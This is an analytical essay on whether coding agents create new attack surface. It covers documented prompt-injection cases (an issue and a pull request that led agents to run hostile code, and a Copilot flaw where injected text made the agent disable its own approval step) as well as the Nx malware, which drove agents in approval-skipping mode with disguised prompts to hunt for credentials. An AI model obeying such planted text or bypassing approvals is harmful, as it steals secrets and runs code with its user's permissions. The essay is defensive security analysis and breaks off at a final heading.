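# Do AI coding agents create a new attack surface, or only another way to run a malicious author's shell?

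## What an embedded shell and a coding agent can each do

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, chooses commands and runs them on a developer's machine. Examples include Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, trace these agents back through tools that completed the line a programmer was typing (2020 to 2022) and chat assistants that wrote code on request (2022 to 2024). Programmers still had to run the code from those earlier tools themselves, whereas agents run it for them. Security researchers disagree about whether this gives attackers a new way in. The question is open to dispute because developers' machines were running strangers' code long before language models existed.

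### How other people's code comes to run

Programmers build most software from packages that other people have published. A package manager downloads these packages, along with any packages they depend on. Some packages need preparation on the user's machine, such as compiling a part written in C, so package managers let authors attach commands that run during installation. In npm, the package manager for JavaScript, the author lists these install scripts in a file called package.json, under names such as "preinstall" and "postinstall". According to npm's reference page, *scripts*, npm passes each line to the operating system's command interpreter, which is /bin/sh on Linux and macOS and cmd.exe on Windows. An install script is therefore an embedded shell, meaning code that an author places in his software to run operating-system commands on the user's machine. npm advises authors on the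 same page that they should almost never need an explicit install script and that compilation is its only valid use, but a malicious author can ignore this advice.

Other languages have equivalents. Python's installer, pip, can run a package's setup.py file during installation. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes a test attack, presented by the company's researchers in August 2025, in which a hostile command in setup.py ran as soon as pip installed the package. Cargo, Rust's build tool, compiles and runs a file named build.rs, if there is one, just before it builds the package. According to Cargo's *Build Scripts*, this script may perform "any number of tasks", but it should not modify files outside a designated output directory, and its output is hidden from the terminal in a normal build. A Makefile, the oldest of these devices, lists build commands for the program make to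 run, and an install script can call make, as an example in npm's documentation does.

A malicious author can also run code through a developer's editor. According to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, an extension to Microsoft's code editor has the same permissions as the editor, so it can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs. A project folder can also contain tasks, which are commands that the editor runs to build or test the project. A trust prompt, in which the developer can declare the folder trusted, determines whether the folder's code may run without further approval.

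All this code runs with the user's own permissions, because an operating system generally gives a program the rights of the person who started it. An install script therefore needs no administrator password to read the user's private keys, cloud credentials and source code and send them elsewhere. GitHub, which owns npm, has explained that attackers also use install scripts to steal credentials immediately instead of waiting for somebody to run the package.

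GitHub has since closed part of this route. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm version 12, released in July 2026, runs the install scripts of dependencies only if the developer has allowed them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the developer lists the packages whose scripts are waiting, approves or denies each, and saves the decisions in package.json for everyone on the project. The scripts ran by default up to version 11, so any earlier attack took place under that default. It is unclear how much the new default will help. Paul McCarty, a vulnerability researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*, expects many developers to approve blocked scripts without looking because they want a finished build. The change also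 does not affect the package's ordinary code, which still runs when the developer's program uses it.

### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent why a project's tests fail. The agent program sends the model a long text containing the vendor's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the developer's request and usually an instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent loads as guidance. The model can only return more text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to read a file, change one or run a command. The agent program carries out the request. Here the model first requests the test files and then proposes the command that runs the tests. The developer approves the command, or a setting approves it automatically. It runs and fails with an error about a missing library.

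The error message then goes back to the model. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) attributes much of an agent's usefulness to this feedback, since the model can react to an error and try again without waiting for a person. Here the model would probably propose installing the missing library and then rerunning the tests. The loop continues until the model returns an answer instead of another tool call.

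When an agent installs the library with npm or pip, any install script that the package manager permits will run, exactly as if the developer had typed the command. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that on a personal laptop, the agent also has its user's access rights and can reach the same secrets. They recommend running the agent in a container or a virtual machine to limit that access.

An agent is less predictable than an install script. A script's author fixes its commands before publishing it, while an agent uses the result of each action to choose the next. NVIDIA's researchers consider it impossible to map with confidence which data and commands a given request will lead to, because the path is likely to differ between runs.

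Commands proposed by the model go through an approval step before they run, and this step can be more or less strict. The strictest setting asks the user about every command. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions* lists what the user should check each time: that the command fits the task, that file paths stay inside the expected folders even after links are followed, that there are no unexpected options, and that any access to sensitive files or the network is necessary. Vyskočil and colleagues accept that such checking is effective, but they predict that most developers will eventually choose "allow all". They don't measure this, but the prediction is plausible given how repetitive the approval dialogs are.

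A middle setting allows some commands and blocks others, but it is weaker than it looks because one program can often do the work of another. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that could not use git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, and used a Python script to do the same things. The loosest setting is an approval-skipping mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. Developers have good reason to want this mode, since an agent that stops at every step saves them little time.

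### Instructions and data in one stream

Conventional software can keep instructions separate from data. If a spreadsheet cell contains the words "delete every file", nothing happens, because the program treats the cell as data. A language model has no comparable separation. It receives the vendor's instructions, the developer's request, a project's README and the error message from a failed test as one sequence of text and processes them, in the words of Maloyan and Namiot, "through the same neural pathway". The model has learned to give weight to markers that indicate where each part came from, but the markers are also input, and nothing outside the model enforces that weight.

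Prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, exploits this mixing of instructions and data. Model developers try to train models to rank the vendor's instructions first, the user's second and anything a tool returns last. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that this reduces attacks without eliminating them. Other researchers separate instructions from data outside the model. Maloyan and Namiot cite CaMeL, a design that limits what untrusted data can influence and that achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. The mixing thus comes from how people commonly build agents, and engineers can at least partly design around it.

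A coding agent can easily encounter untrusted text. NVIDIA's researchers found that Cursor's standing instructions directed the model to consult a repository's issues (reports of bugs and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Outsiders can usually submit both to a public repository. The researchers first planted an issue with instructions to run a command, supposedly to reproduce a bug. When asked to help resolve the open issues, a demonstration version of Anthropic's Computer Use Agent ran the command. Cursor recognised it as a download of remote code, warned the user and refused to run it. The researchers then put the hostile code in a package and opened a pull request that added the package to the project's dependencies. When asked to review the open pull requests, Cursor fetched the changes and installed the dependencies to test them, which ran the hostile code in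 the package's setup.py.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this experiment. The harmful code was an ordinary embedded shell, and a human reviewer would also have run it if they had installed the dependencies before reading the change. But the project's maintainers had not accepted the package, and the developer had asked only for a review.

Security specialists call a program in Cursor's position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority can trick it into using that authority for them. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing records. A user without that permission names the records as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites them. The user does not have to break into the compiler, because it follows his instructions with its own permission. In NVIDIA's test, the permission belonged to the developer who had started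 the agent, and the instructions came from a stranger's pull request.

Text that a coding agent reads can sometimes disable the requirement for user approval. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that Microsoft patched in August 2025. Text in an issue or a code comment could lead the agent to edit its own settings file and switch approval off. The agent then ran further commands without asking the user.

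### What counts as attack surface

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) informally describes an attack surface as all the ways an attacker can get into a system and possibly harm it. It then formally defines the surface as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. M is the set of methods, the parts of the program that take in data from outside or send data out. C is the set of channels, such as network connections, through which an outsider can communicate with the program. I is the set of untrusted data items, mainly files, that those methods read or write and that an attacker can use to pass data to the program indirectly.

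Manadhata and colleagues weight each of these resources by the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort needed to gain access to it. They add up these ratios separately for methods, channels and data items, and use the three sums to compare systems. A larger surface indicates that an attacker is likely to need less effort to exploit existing flaws and can do more harm with them, but it does not imply that there are more flaws.

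A text viewer displays the contents of a README, the text file that introduces a project. Strictly speaking, the file belongs to the viewer's set I, since one of the viewer's methods reads it, but an attacker who controls only the words can do nothing with them unless the viewer has a bug. When a coding agent reads the same README, the words join the text from which the model produces its next command. The attacker can then use them to cause damage with the user's permissions, and may need to write only a paragraph. The outputs of an agent's tools, such as web pages, issues and error messages, also count because the 2007 definition includes data that a method receives after calling another system.

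The scoring method that Manadhata and colleagues used in 2007 would miss most of this difference. It estimates damage from attributes such as a method's privileges and a data item's type, and effort from the access rights an attacker needs. The viewer and the agent run as the same user and read the same file, so they would score alike on the README. But Manadhata and colleagues present these estimates as one way of applying a more general framework, and the underlying ratio of damage to effort does differ between the two programs.

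### Two arguments and four questions

The sceptical argument is that a coding agent gives a malicious author nothing new. A malicious author is an attacker who can get his own code installed or run, so he already has a shell with the user's permissions. Using an agent instead adds a model that may fail or refuse.

The opposing argument is that people who never got any code onto the machine can still steer an agent through the text it reads. Also on this view, when a model writes the commands as it runs, security software has no fixed script to inspect, and a developer who consents to the agent is no longer consenting to particular behaviour.

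Four questions determine which argument fits a given attack. For an ordinary install script, all four have fairly clear answers.

1. Who could write the attacking input? An install script comes from the package's publisher or from someone who has hijacked the package. The least capable attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's scheme, the "content injector", can publish no tools or extensions and works only through such things as issues, pull requests, code comments and web pages.

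2. What did the model add or lose against a fixed script? A script needs no model's cooperation, but it can do only what its author foresaw. A model can adapt to the machine it finds, and it can also refuse, as Cursor did when the command stood openly in an issue.

3. What could a scanner or a monitor have seen? A scanner examines files before they run, while endpoint monitoring watches processes, files and network connections on the machine. Microsoft's marketplace for VS Code extensions checks every new version with several antivirus engines and also runs it in an isolated virtual machine, which can work when the hostile behaviour is in the package. Even fixed code can slip through: NVIDIA's researchers disguised their script until it passed the basic protections of Windows Defender.

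4. Whose trust decision did the attack rely on? With an install script it is the decision to install the package, and since npm 12 also the decision to let its script run. With an agent it may be the approval of one command, or a choice made weeks earlier to skip approvals, by someone who had never seen the text that the agent would later read.

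## The case that nothing is new: the poisoned Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, an attacker put a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension into Cursor's extension marketplace. The genuine extension lets developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside their editor. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the tampered copy was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users. The harmful part was ordinary code that needed no model, so the incident supports the sceptics, who doubt that agents create a new attack surface, more than it supports their opponents.

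### What the extension did

Cursor first named one malicious version, 2.1.313, and added 2.1.312 the next day, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (anoni.net community, 2026). The most detailed analysis comes from Phorion, which sells endpoint monitoring for Macs and detected the attack. Its chief executive explains in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) that the attacker inserted a short program in front of the genuine extension's code. The editor ran this program as soon as it loaded the file, so the developer did not have to open Claude Code or click on anything. OpenSourceMalware counted 66 inserted lines and found the rest of the package identical to the official one (*Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor*, 2026).

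The inserted code tried to give the attacker lasting remote access through SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to another computer and running commands on it. It added the attacker's key to those accepted for the user's account and tried to turn on the service that accepts SSH logins. It also opened a connection from the user's machine to the attacker's server, which the attacker could use to get back in. This technique, called a reverse tunnel, gets around firewalls that block incoming traffic. Finally, the code installed scripts that would survive a restart and retry the connection about once a minute.

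The code also sent the attacker a description of the machine, including its name, the user's name, the operating system, the public internet address and the email address in the user's Git settings. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* adds that it sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) that looked like keys, tokens or passwords. Hall told the site that the names would still show the attacker which machines held cloud credentials and were worth accessing first.

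Remote access failed on most machines because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. Hall also found programming mistakes. On a Mac, the code tried to turn on the service only if a check of the remote login setting returned the word "Off". Without administrator rights, the check returned an error message, so the code skipped that step. On Windows, it passed the equivalent command to a Unix shell, which a standard Windows installation does not have.

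Cursor said this part of the attack would fail except in "highly unusual circumstances" in which the editor was running with administrator rights. Hall was more cautious, saying the attacker's key would work if a Mac's owner had already enabled remote login or enabled it later. His caution seems justified, since neither adding the key nor opening the tunnel requires administrator rights. In its notice, Cursor did not report how many machines the attacker could have logged in to. The hosting provider has since taken the attacker's server offline, but uninstalling the extension does not remove the key or the scripts.

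### How the package reached the marketplace

OpenSourceMalware and Phorion initially reported that the malicious version was on Open VSX, an open marketplace that several editors share. On 30 October, Phorion corrected its report to say that it was on Cursor's own marketplace. The extension appeared there under Anthropic's verified name, which led one independent researcher to title his post "Anthropic hacked". According to the anoni.net community, an Anthropic employee replied that somebody had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload a copy that Anthropic had neither built nor published. As of 2 November, neither company had explained how this happened.

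Later that month, Cursor said that the attacker had used a stolen credential to place the malicious copies directly in the marketplace's cache, the store of files from which it serves downloads (update quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* traces the theft to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions, some of which contained readable credentials. The attacker used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, then used a stolen internal credential to reach the cache.

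This explanation supports Anthropic's denial. The attacker replaced the files behind a genuine listing, so users saw Anthropic's name even though the attacker didn't need to log in as Anthropic. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* also reports that the attack compromised neither Anthropic's genuine extension nor Open VSX. The account comes mainly from Cursor's own investigation, but it is credible partly because it places the fault with Cursor and one of its suppliers.

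Coding agents did play an indirect part. The stolen records existed because people had used Cursor's agent, and some of those sessions included credentials, so a company that keeps such records holds secrets worth stealing. But the attacker did not get the records by steering an agent, and older kinds of record can leak in the same way. Cursor also lost credentials that users had sent to its support staff, for example.

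### A payload that needed no model

The package contained a genuine copy of Anthropic's software, but the attacker did not use its model. The inserted code was an ordinary embedded shell that relied on standard components for starting programs, handling files and using the network. It would have worked equally well in an extension that changes the editor's colours, since that extension would have had the same permissions.

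A model might have avoided one of the mistakes, because an agent that received the Mac's error message would probably have recognised it as a refusal and tried something else. But it would still have lacked administrator rights, and Hall found no exploit in the code for obtaining them. The attacker chose to send only the names of environment variables, but code that can read the names can also read the values, so the script could have stolen the values too without a model.

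Conventional methods could also detect the attack. The payload was fixed code, so Cursor could publish fingerprints of the malicious files for other companies to search for. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Help Net Security that monitoring should catch a coding extension planting SSH keys "in seconds". This is plausible, because such an extension has no obvious reason to change who can log in to the machine. The package was nevertheless available on the marketplace for 11 hours.

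The attack relied on the consent users gave when they installed Anthropic's extension. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so some victims probably made no decision on 29 October. Checking the publisher's name would not have protected them, because the listing was genuine.

Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* compares the incident with the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which one trusted update exposed thousands of customers. The consultancy argues that the strategy is old but that AI coding tools now occupy a similar position, close to a company's code and credentials. Sceptics can accept this, because every tool a developer installs adds a supplier whose compromise would be dangerous. AI tools have added several such suppliers without changing what a compromised one can do.

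Editor extensions had already shown this in May 2026, when someone published a malicious version of Nx Console, a build-system extension with more than 2.2 million installations. *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that the malicious version targeted developers' credentials, cloud tokens and the secrets of automated build systems. GitHub announced the next day that about 3,800 of its internal repositories had been copied after a poisoned VS Code extension compromised an employee's device. GitHub did not name the extension, but it was probably Nx Console, since the chief executive of Nx confirmed that his company was working with GitHub and Microsoft on the effects of the malicious version.

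### The sceptical argument step by step

The sceptical argument generalises from attacks like these:

1. A malicious author's code runs with the permissions of the user who installed it.
2. A coding agent that the same user starts has at most the same permissions.
3. Therefore, anything the author could make the agent do, his own code could do directly.
4. Therefore, the author gains no new power by going through the agent.

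Sceptics then conclude that coding agents add no attack surface. Some readers of LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, have made similar arguments.

Step 1 is true of any code that runs, but npm 12 no longer runs install scripts by default. Until the developer approves the script or runs the package, the package's author has only placed files on the machine. If its settings allow, an agent that reads those files while trying to finish a build might approve the script itself, letting the author's code run when it otherwise might not have.

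Step 2 holds for an agent on a personal laptop, and an agent in a container usually has fewer permissions than its user. A possible exception is an agent with access to a remote service that the user's other programs never contact, such as a company's issue tracker. But the agent's login is often stored on the same machine, where the author's code can read it. The code may also be able to start the agent and give it instructions. In either case, the author reaches the service because his code is already running.

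Step 3 follows from the first two if "could do" refers to permissions. It does not follow that a fixed script is as convenient as an agent that can adapt to an unfamiliar machine. Sceptics can reply that an embedded shell can get help from a human or a model. The tunnel in the October attack would have given a human attacker a command line, and he could have read the errors that defeated his script. Malware can also use a model, as the code in the Nx packages did in 2025.

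This reply is correct about what an attacker can do, but it ignores how much work he must do. A person cannot explore 5,000 machines by hand in a few hours, while a model could examine many of them at once. A malicious author may therefore save labour by using an agent, even though he gains no permissions. Using one may also make him easier or harder to detect. None of this contradicts Step 4, which concerns only his power over the machine. With that restriction, the argument is valid for an attacker whose code is already running.

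### Thompson's compiler and Chen's hatchway

The idea that users are at the mercy of the people who write their software is much older than coding agents. Its best-known statement is the 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. Thompson described a change to a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into a form a computer can run. When the altered compiler translated the Unix login program, it inserted a back door that accepted a password known to the attacker. Reading the login program's source code would not reveal the back door.

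A careful reader might still find the change in the compiler's source code, so Thompson added another. When the compiler was translating a new copy of itself, it now inserted both changes into that copy. The attacker could then delete both changes from the source code, and every later compiler built with the altered one would still inherit the back door. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

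The October attack was much cruder, but it illustrates the same weakness. The attacker changed the copy that Cursor's marketplace delivered, so inspecting Anthropic's source code would not have revealed the problem. Thompson's lecture supports the sceptics' claim that a developer who installs other people's programs has already given those people great power, but not the claim that nobody else can acquire it. Thompson considers an attacker who can change the compiler, not a stranger who can only send the user a message.

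Raymond Chen, a Microsoft engineer, developed a rule for deciding whether a reported weakness is a security flaw. He has applied it in a long series of posts on his blog, The Old New Thing, under the phrase "it rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway". The phrase comes from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a character trapped in an airlock thinks of an escape that would work only if he were already outside.

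In a typical report of the kind Chen rejects, somebody discovers that a program will load a hostile file if an attacker places it in the program's own folder. But only an administrator can write to that folder, and an administrator can already run any code on the machine. The attacker must therefore already have the power that the attack is supposed to give him. To test a report, Chen asks who the attacker is, who the victim is, and what the attacker has gained.

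Chen's test supports the sceptics in the case of the October extension. Suppose the 66 lines had started Claude Code and told it to search the user's files. A report calling this a flaw in Claude Code would fail the test, because the attacker's code could already read the files. The relevant flaw was the one that let the attacker into the marketplace.

The same test gives a different result when the attacker starts with less access. A stranger can open an issue in a public repository but cannot run commands on the maintainers' computers. If a maintainer's agent reads the issue and runs a command from it, the stranger has gained the kind of power Chen looks for. Software companies have long treated comparable cases as security flaws. When a document can make a viewer run code, for example, the vendor fixes the viewer, even though the viewer's author could always have run code on the same machine.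 Microsoft likewise patched the approval flaw in GitHub Copilot.

### The missing premise

The sceptical argument shows that an agent gives no new power to people, such as a malicious extension author, who can already get code run on a developer's machine without the agent. To conclude that agents add no attack surface, a sceptic must also assume that everyone who can steer the agent belongs to that group. A single person who can steer the agent but has no other way to get code run on the machine would make that assumption false.

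The premise is often true. A package's publisher writes both its documentation and its code, and once the developer has run the code, hostile instructions in the documentation give the publisher no additional power. Much the same is true of a repository's owner if the developer builds and runs the project. The sceptical argument may seem so convincing to people who think mainly about malicious packages because the same person writes the text and the code in those cases.

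The premise fails when an agent obeys text from someone whose code the developer has not run, as the demonstration agent did in NVIDIA's test with a planted issue. Cursor refused the same command, so whether an attacker can steer an agent depends on the agent and on how the attacker words the text. But the premise covers everyone who can steer an agent, and one product's refusal does not make it true of another.

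A sceptic might defend the premise by enlarging R to include everyone who could persuade the developer to run a command. The stranger who opens an issue may then belong to R. Strangers have always been able to write misleading instructions, and some developers have always followed them. For example, some web pages invent a fault and tell visitors to paste a command to fix it.

This reply is partly right, because text could lead to running code before agents existed. But it turns a claim about permissions into one about persuasion. Someone with a shell can run commands directly, whereas a person who receives a suspicious command can refuse it or ask a colleague. To show that an agent adds nothing, the sceptic would need evidence that agents are no easier to mislead than the developers who use them, and that those developers would have read the same text and acted on it. The October attack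 cannot provide that evidence, because the attacker never had to persuade a developer or a model.

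## Malware that asked a model to search: the Nx packages

The attacker behind the poisoned Claude Code extension did not use the model that came with it. Fourteen months earlier, in August 2025, another attacker published tampered versions of Nx, a JavaScript build system with millions of downloads a week. Installing one ran a JavaScript program that used any of three coding agents it found for part of its search for secrets, though it could have searched unaided. The program also stole credentials with ordinary code, so the two methods can be compared on the same machines.

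### How the attacker obtained the right to publish

The attacker got in through a workflow, an automatic job on GitHub, that the Nx team added on 21 August 2025 to check the titles of pull requests. Juri Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, the team's account of the attack, that the workflow passed each title to a shell without cleaning it, so commands in a title would run. Anybody could open a pull request, and the commands ran with the project's permissions.

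The team removed the workflow from its main branch the next day, but copies remained on older branches. The attacker opened a pull request that triggered one of these copies and ran commands through it. The commands started the team's publishing job with an altered script, which sent the attacker the npm token used to publish Nx packages.

The workflow thus ran a stranger's text as a command without any language model reading it. Attackers had exploited a similar flaw against the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024. The usual fix is to make the program treat the title only as data, which is much harder when a model reads the text. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) estimates that Claude Code wrote the flawed workflow, but human programmers make the same mistake.

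On 26 August, the attacker used the token to publish 19 malicious versions of 8 packages in about two hours. OSV's *MAL-2025-41443* (2025), which reproduces the Nx team's security advisory, records that npm removed the versions of the main package about four hours after the first appeared. Two smaller packages stayed up until the next morning.

Some victims never chose to install Nx. At the time, the genuine Nx Console extension downloaded the newest version of the nx package to check its version number, so opening an editor that had the extension installed was enough to run the attacker's install script. The malicious version of Nx Console that appeared in May 2026 was part of a separate incident.

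### What the script did itself and what it delegated

The script stopped immediately on Windows. On other systems, it copied the environment variables and the user's npm settings, both of which can contain credentials. It also ran GitHub's command-line tool to get the user's login token, and neither step required a model.

The script then looked for three terminal coding agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started each one it found in a mode that skips approval and prompted the model to search the disk and write the locations of certain files to a list.

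Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) explain in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* that ordinary code then read every file on the list and encoded the contents. It uploaded them, along with the credentials it had already collected, to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The script also changed the user's terminal settings so that opening a new terminal would try to shut down the computer.

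Being careful about approvals gave victims little protection, because the script chose the mode that skips them. But *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the cloud security company Wiz's study of the leaked data, found cases in which Claude Code still required approval for that mode.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, found at least one secret in 1,079 of the attacker's repositories. These repositories held 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of which still worked when GitGuardian checked. Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets had leaked. These counts leave out machines where the script collected data but could not upload it because the upload required a GitHub login.

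Two days later, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 82,901 secrets in them. The fixed part of the script had obtained the tokens by running GitHub's tool.

### Four prompts on one Mac

The attacker changed his prompt as he released new versions. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, examined 11 of the 19 versions and found four prompts. McCarty, then head of research at the security company Safety, ran each of them on a Mac with Gemini and with Claude Code, using the same approval-skipping modes as the malware. He gives these success rates:

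| Prompt | Analysed versions | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find wallets and keys in named folders | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| 2. Find text files, as part of a supposed security test | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 3. Find text and settings files | 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 4. Find settings files, leaving out source code | 2 | 50% | 50% |

The first prompt was an open request for cryptocurrency wallets and private keys. Claude refused it every time, but Gemini always complied, and listed 37,810 files in the run that McCarty describes in detail.

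The second prompt claimed that the search was an authorised security test and asked for ordinary text files. Claude now complied and listed 181,071 files. Gemini at first searched only the empty folder where McCarty had started it. On a second run, it searched more widely and listed about 408,000 files.

Gemini failed with the third prompt because the script needed the list to be outside Gemini's starting folder, and Gemini would not write there. Claude succeeded in two of ten runs. With the fourth prompt, Gemini created the list in two of five runs but then reported that it could not. Claude listed 89 files each time, though not always the same ones.

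The attacker therefore faced two different obstacles. Claude was less cooperative with the first prompt because of its purpose, and disguising that purpose helped. Gemini would look for wallets but often searched only one folder, so it did best with the first prompt, which named the places to search. The changes that helped with Claude therefore made Gemini less useful to the attacker.

They also made the search less precise. The first prompt targeted files likely to be worth stealing, while the second also covered README and licence files. A list of 181,071 text files is little help to a thief, even though it counts as a success in the table.

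### Weighting the prompts

The four success rates can be combined into one estimate for each agent. Suppose a victim was equally likely to install any of the 11 versions McCarty analysed and had a working agent. Seven versions carried the first prompt, one the second, one the third and two the fourth, so the expected success rates are:

- Gemini: (7 × 100 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 50) / 11 ≈ 77%
- Claude: (7 × 0 + 1 × 100 + 1 × 20 + 2 × 50) / 11 = 20%

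These percentages are rough. They come from one researcher, whose employer sells protection against malicious packages, and from a few runs on one computer with the models of 2025. McCarty reported no tests of Amazon Q. His summary also does not fully match the runs he describes. For the fourth prompt, he gives both agents 50%, although Gemini succeeded in two of five runs and Claude apparently in all of them. Using 40% and 100% instead changes the totals to about 75% for Gemini and 29% for Claude.

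Researchers also disagree about which version carried which prompt. Wiz assigns the second prompt to nx 21.7.0, but McCarty found the third prompt in that version. Using Wiz's assignment would raise each total by less than eight percentage points.

The assumption of equal installs matters more. Nx Console always downloaded the newest version, so its users were most likely to get the prompt that stayed newest the longest. According to the times in the Nx advisory, the first prompt was newest for about 77 minutes, the second for 23, the third for 20 and the fourth for 127. If these users opened their editors at a steady rate, McCarty's summary figures imply success rates of about 62% for Gemini and 37% for Claude. If Claude always complied with the fourth prompt, its rate also rises to 62%.

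Claude's overall rate could thus be anywhere from 20% to 62% based on the same test results. The calculation supports the conclusion that the model step was unreliable, but it cannot show which agent was safer for the victims as a whole.

### How often the model step worked on victims

The leaked repositories provide better evidence because they record what happened on real machines. GitGuardian found that 33% of the compromised systems had at least one of the targeted agents. The script tried to use an agent on 366 systems, and only 95 (26%) produced the list of files. GitGuardian suggests that many agents refused, some explicitly declining to help collect credentials.

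Wiz found agents on about half of the victims' machines in its data. Claude was the most common, followed by Gemini on roughly 15% and Amazon Q on 5%. Many calls failed before the model could refuse, for example because the user had run out of credit or had not set up the login properly.

Claude refused in almost a quarter of interactions, and Amazon Q, which used Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because it was restricted to a working folder. Wiz also reports that mentioning penetration testing in the second prompt led to refusals, although Claude accepted the same prompt on McCarty's machine.

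Wiz says the model step stole data in under a quarter of cases overall. This is close to GitGuardian's 26%, but the two figures may measure different things. Wiz had data on more than a thousand victims and found 250 cases of leaked files, which suggests that its "quarter" refers to all victims, including those without an agent. By that measure, GitGuardian's 95 lists would be about 9% of all compromised systems. GitGuardian published its count within two days of the attack, so Wiz may have had fuller data.

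Even a successful search often found nothing of value. In many cases the agent looked only in Nx's own folder, and the script uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless files. This probably happened because npm starts an install script in the folder of the package it belongs to. McCarty had expected the second prompt to find credentials in the source folders of people who used Nx Console. It may have done so for some of them, but Wiz's data suggest that many searches never reached a folder likely to contain credentials.

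Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the more than 20,000 files that the agents listed and the script uploaded. It put the whole leak at over 2,000 verified secrets, so the agents contributed less than 5% of the total. Their share is still below 10% if the total is instead the roughly 1,100 valid secrets that GitGuardian found. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, the main target of the first prompt.

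### What a fixed search would have achieved

The obvious alternative was a few lines of code that search the user's folders and record every file whose name matches a pattern. The attacker had already specified the folders, file names and search depth in the first prompt, which is nearly everything such code needs.

A fixed search can also fail. It may lack permission to read a folder, and it misses a secret in a file whose name the author did not foresee. Delegating the search did not remove the permission limit, since the operating system also blocked Gemini from reading some folders on McCarty's Mac. But fixed code does not refuse, run out of credit or depend on the victim having installed an agent. It would have run on all the compromised machines, at least half of which had no agent to call.

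The attacker may have hoped that a model could adapt when a command failed. On McCarty's Mac, Gemini's first search command failed because it used options that macOS does not support. Gemini read the error, removed the options and tried again. A badly tested script would have stopped there, much as the October extension did when a Mac returned an unexpected message. But the attacker could easily have avoided this problem, because he was targeting only macOS and Linux and his script already used standard file-handling functions that work on both.

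Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), based on an interview with McCarty, goes further and argues that a model can use its training and information about the machine to work out where secrets are likely to be. This would be an advantage over a list of file names, because a model could read a project's documentation, find out where the team keeps its passwords and search that folder even if it were an unusual one.

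The Nx attack did not test that ability. In the first prompt, the attacker asked the model only to match file names, and in the others told it not to read the files' contents except as needed to recognise plain text. The attacker had delegated the part of the job that needed the least judgement, so the poor results show that a model is a bad substitute for a simple file search. They are much weaker evidence about attackers who ask a model to do something that fixed code does badly.

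Delegating the search might also have made the malware harder to recognise. McCarty compares it to living off the land, in which an attacker uses legitimate tools already on the machine instead of bringing his own. A scanner that looks for code searching the disk for keys would find only a paragraph of English and a call to a well-known program. Wiz accepts that this flexibility and novelty might help malware avoid detection, but adds that each extra condition the malware depends on is another way for it to fail.

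Any such benefit was small here because the rest of the script was conspicuous, readable code that collected tokens and uploaded them. Gooding and colleagues report that their company's scanner flagged the packages shortly after publication. In *s1ngularity*, Kurmi (2025) ran one of the malicious versions under a monitoring tool, which flagged its connections to GitHub because installing a package does not normally require them. The prompt could also serve as a fingerprint, since every copy of a given version contained the same text. It is harder to say whether monitoring can recognise the call to an agent when the rest of the malware is less obvious.

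The attacker may have been experimenting. McCarty thinks the attacker was testing prompts on live victims, since a trial run would have revealed how badly the third one worked. The third prompt came only 23 minutes after the second. Changing a list of file names in a script takes no longer than rewriting a prompt, and the result is easier to predict.

The sceptics' claim about permissions holds in this case, since the script started the agents as the same user. Using the agents made the attack less reliable and found a small number of additional secrets. With little extra effort, the attacker could have run a fixed search and then called the agents, and it is unclear why he did not.

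### The prompt in Amazon's extension

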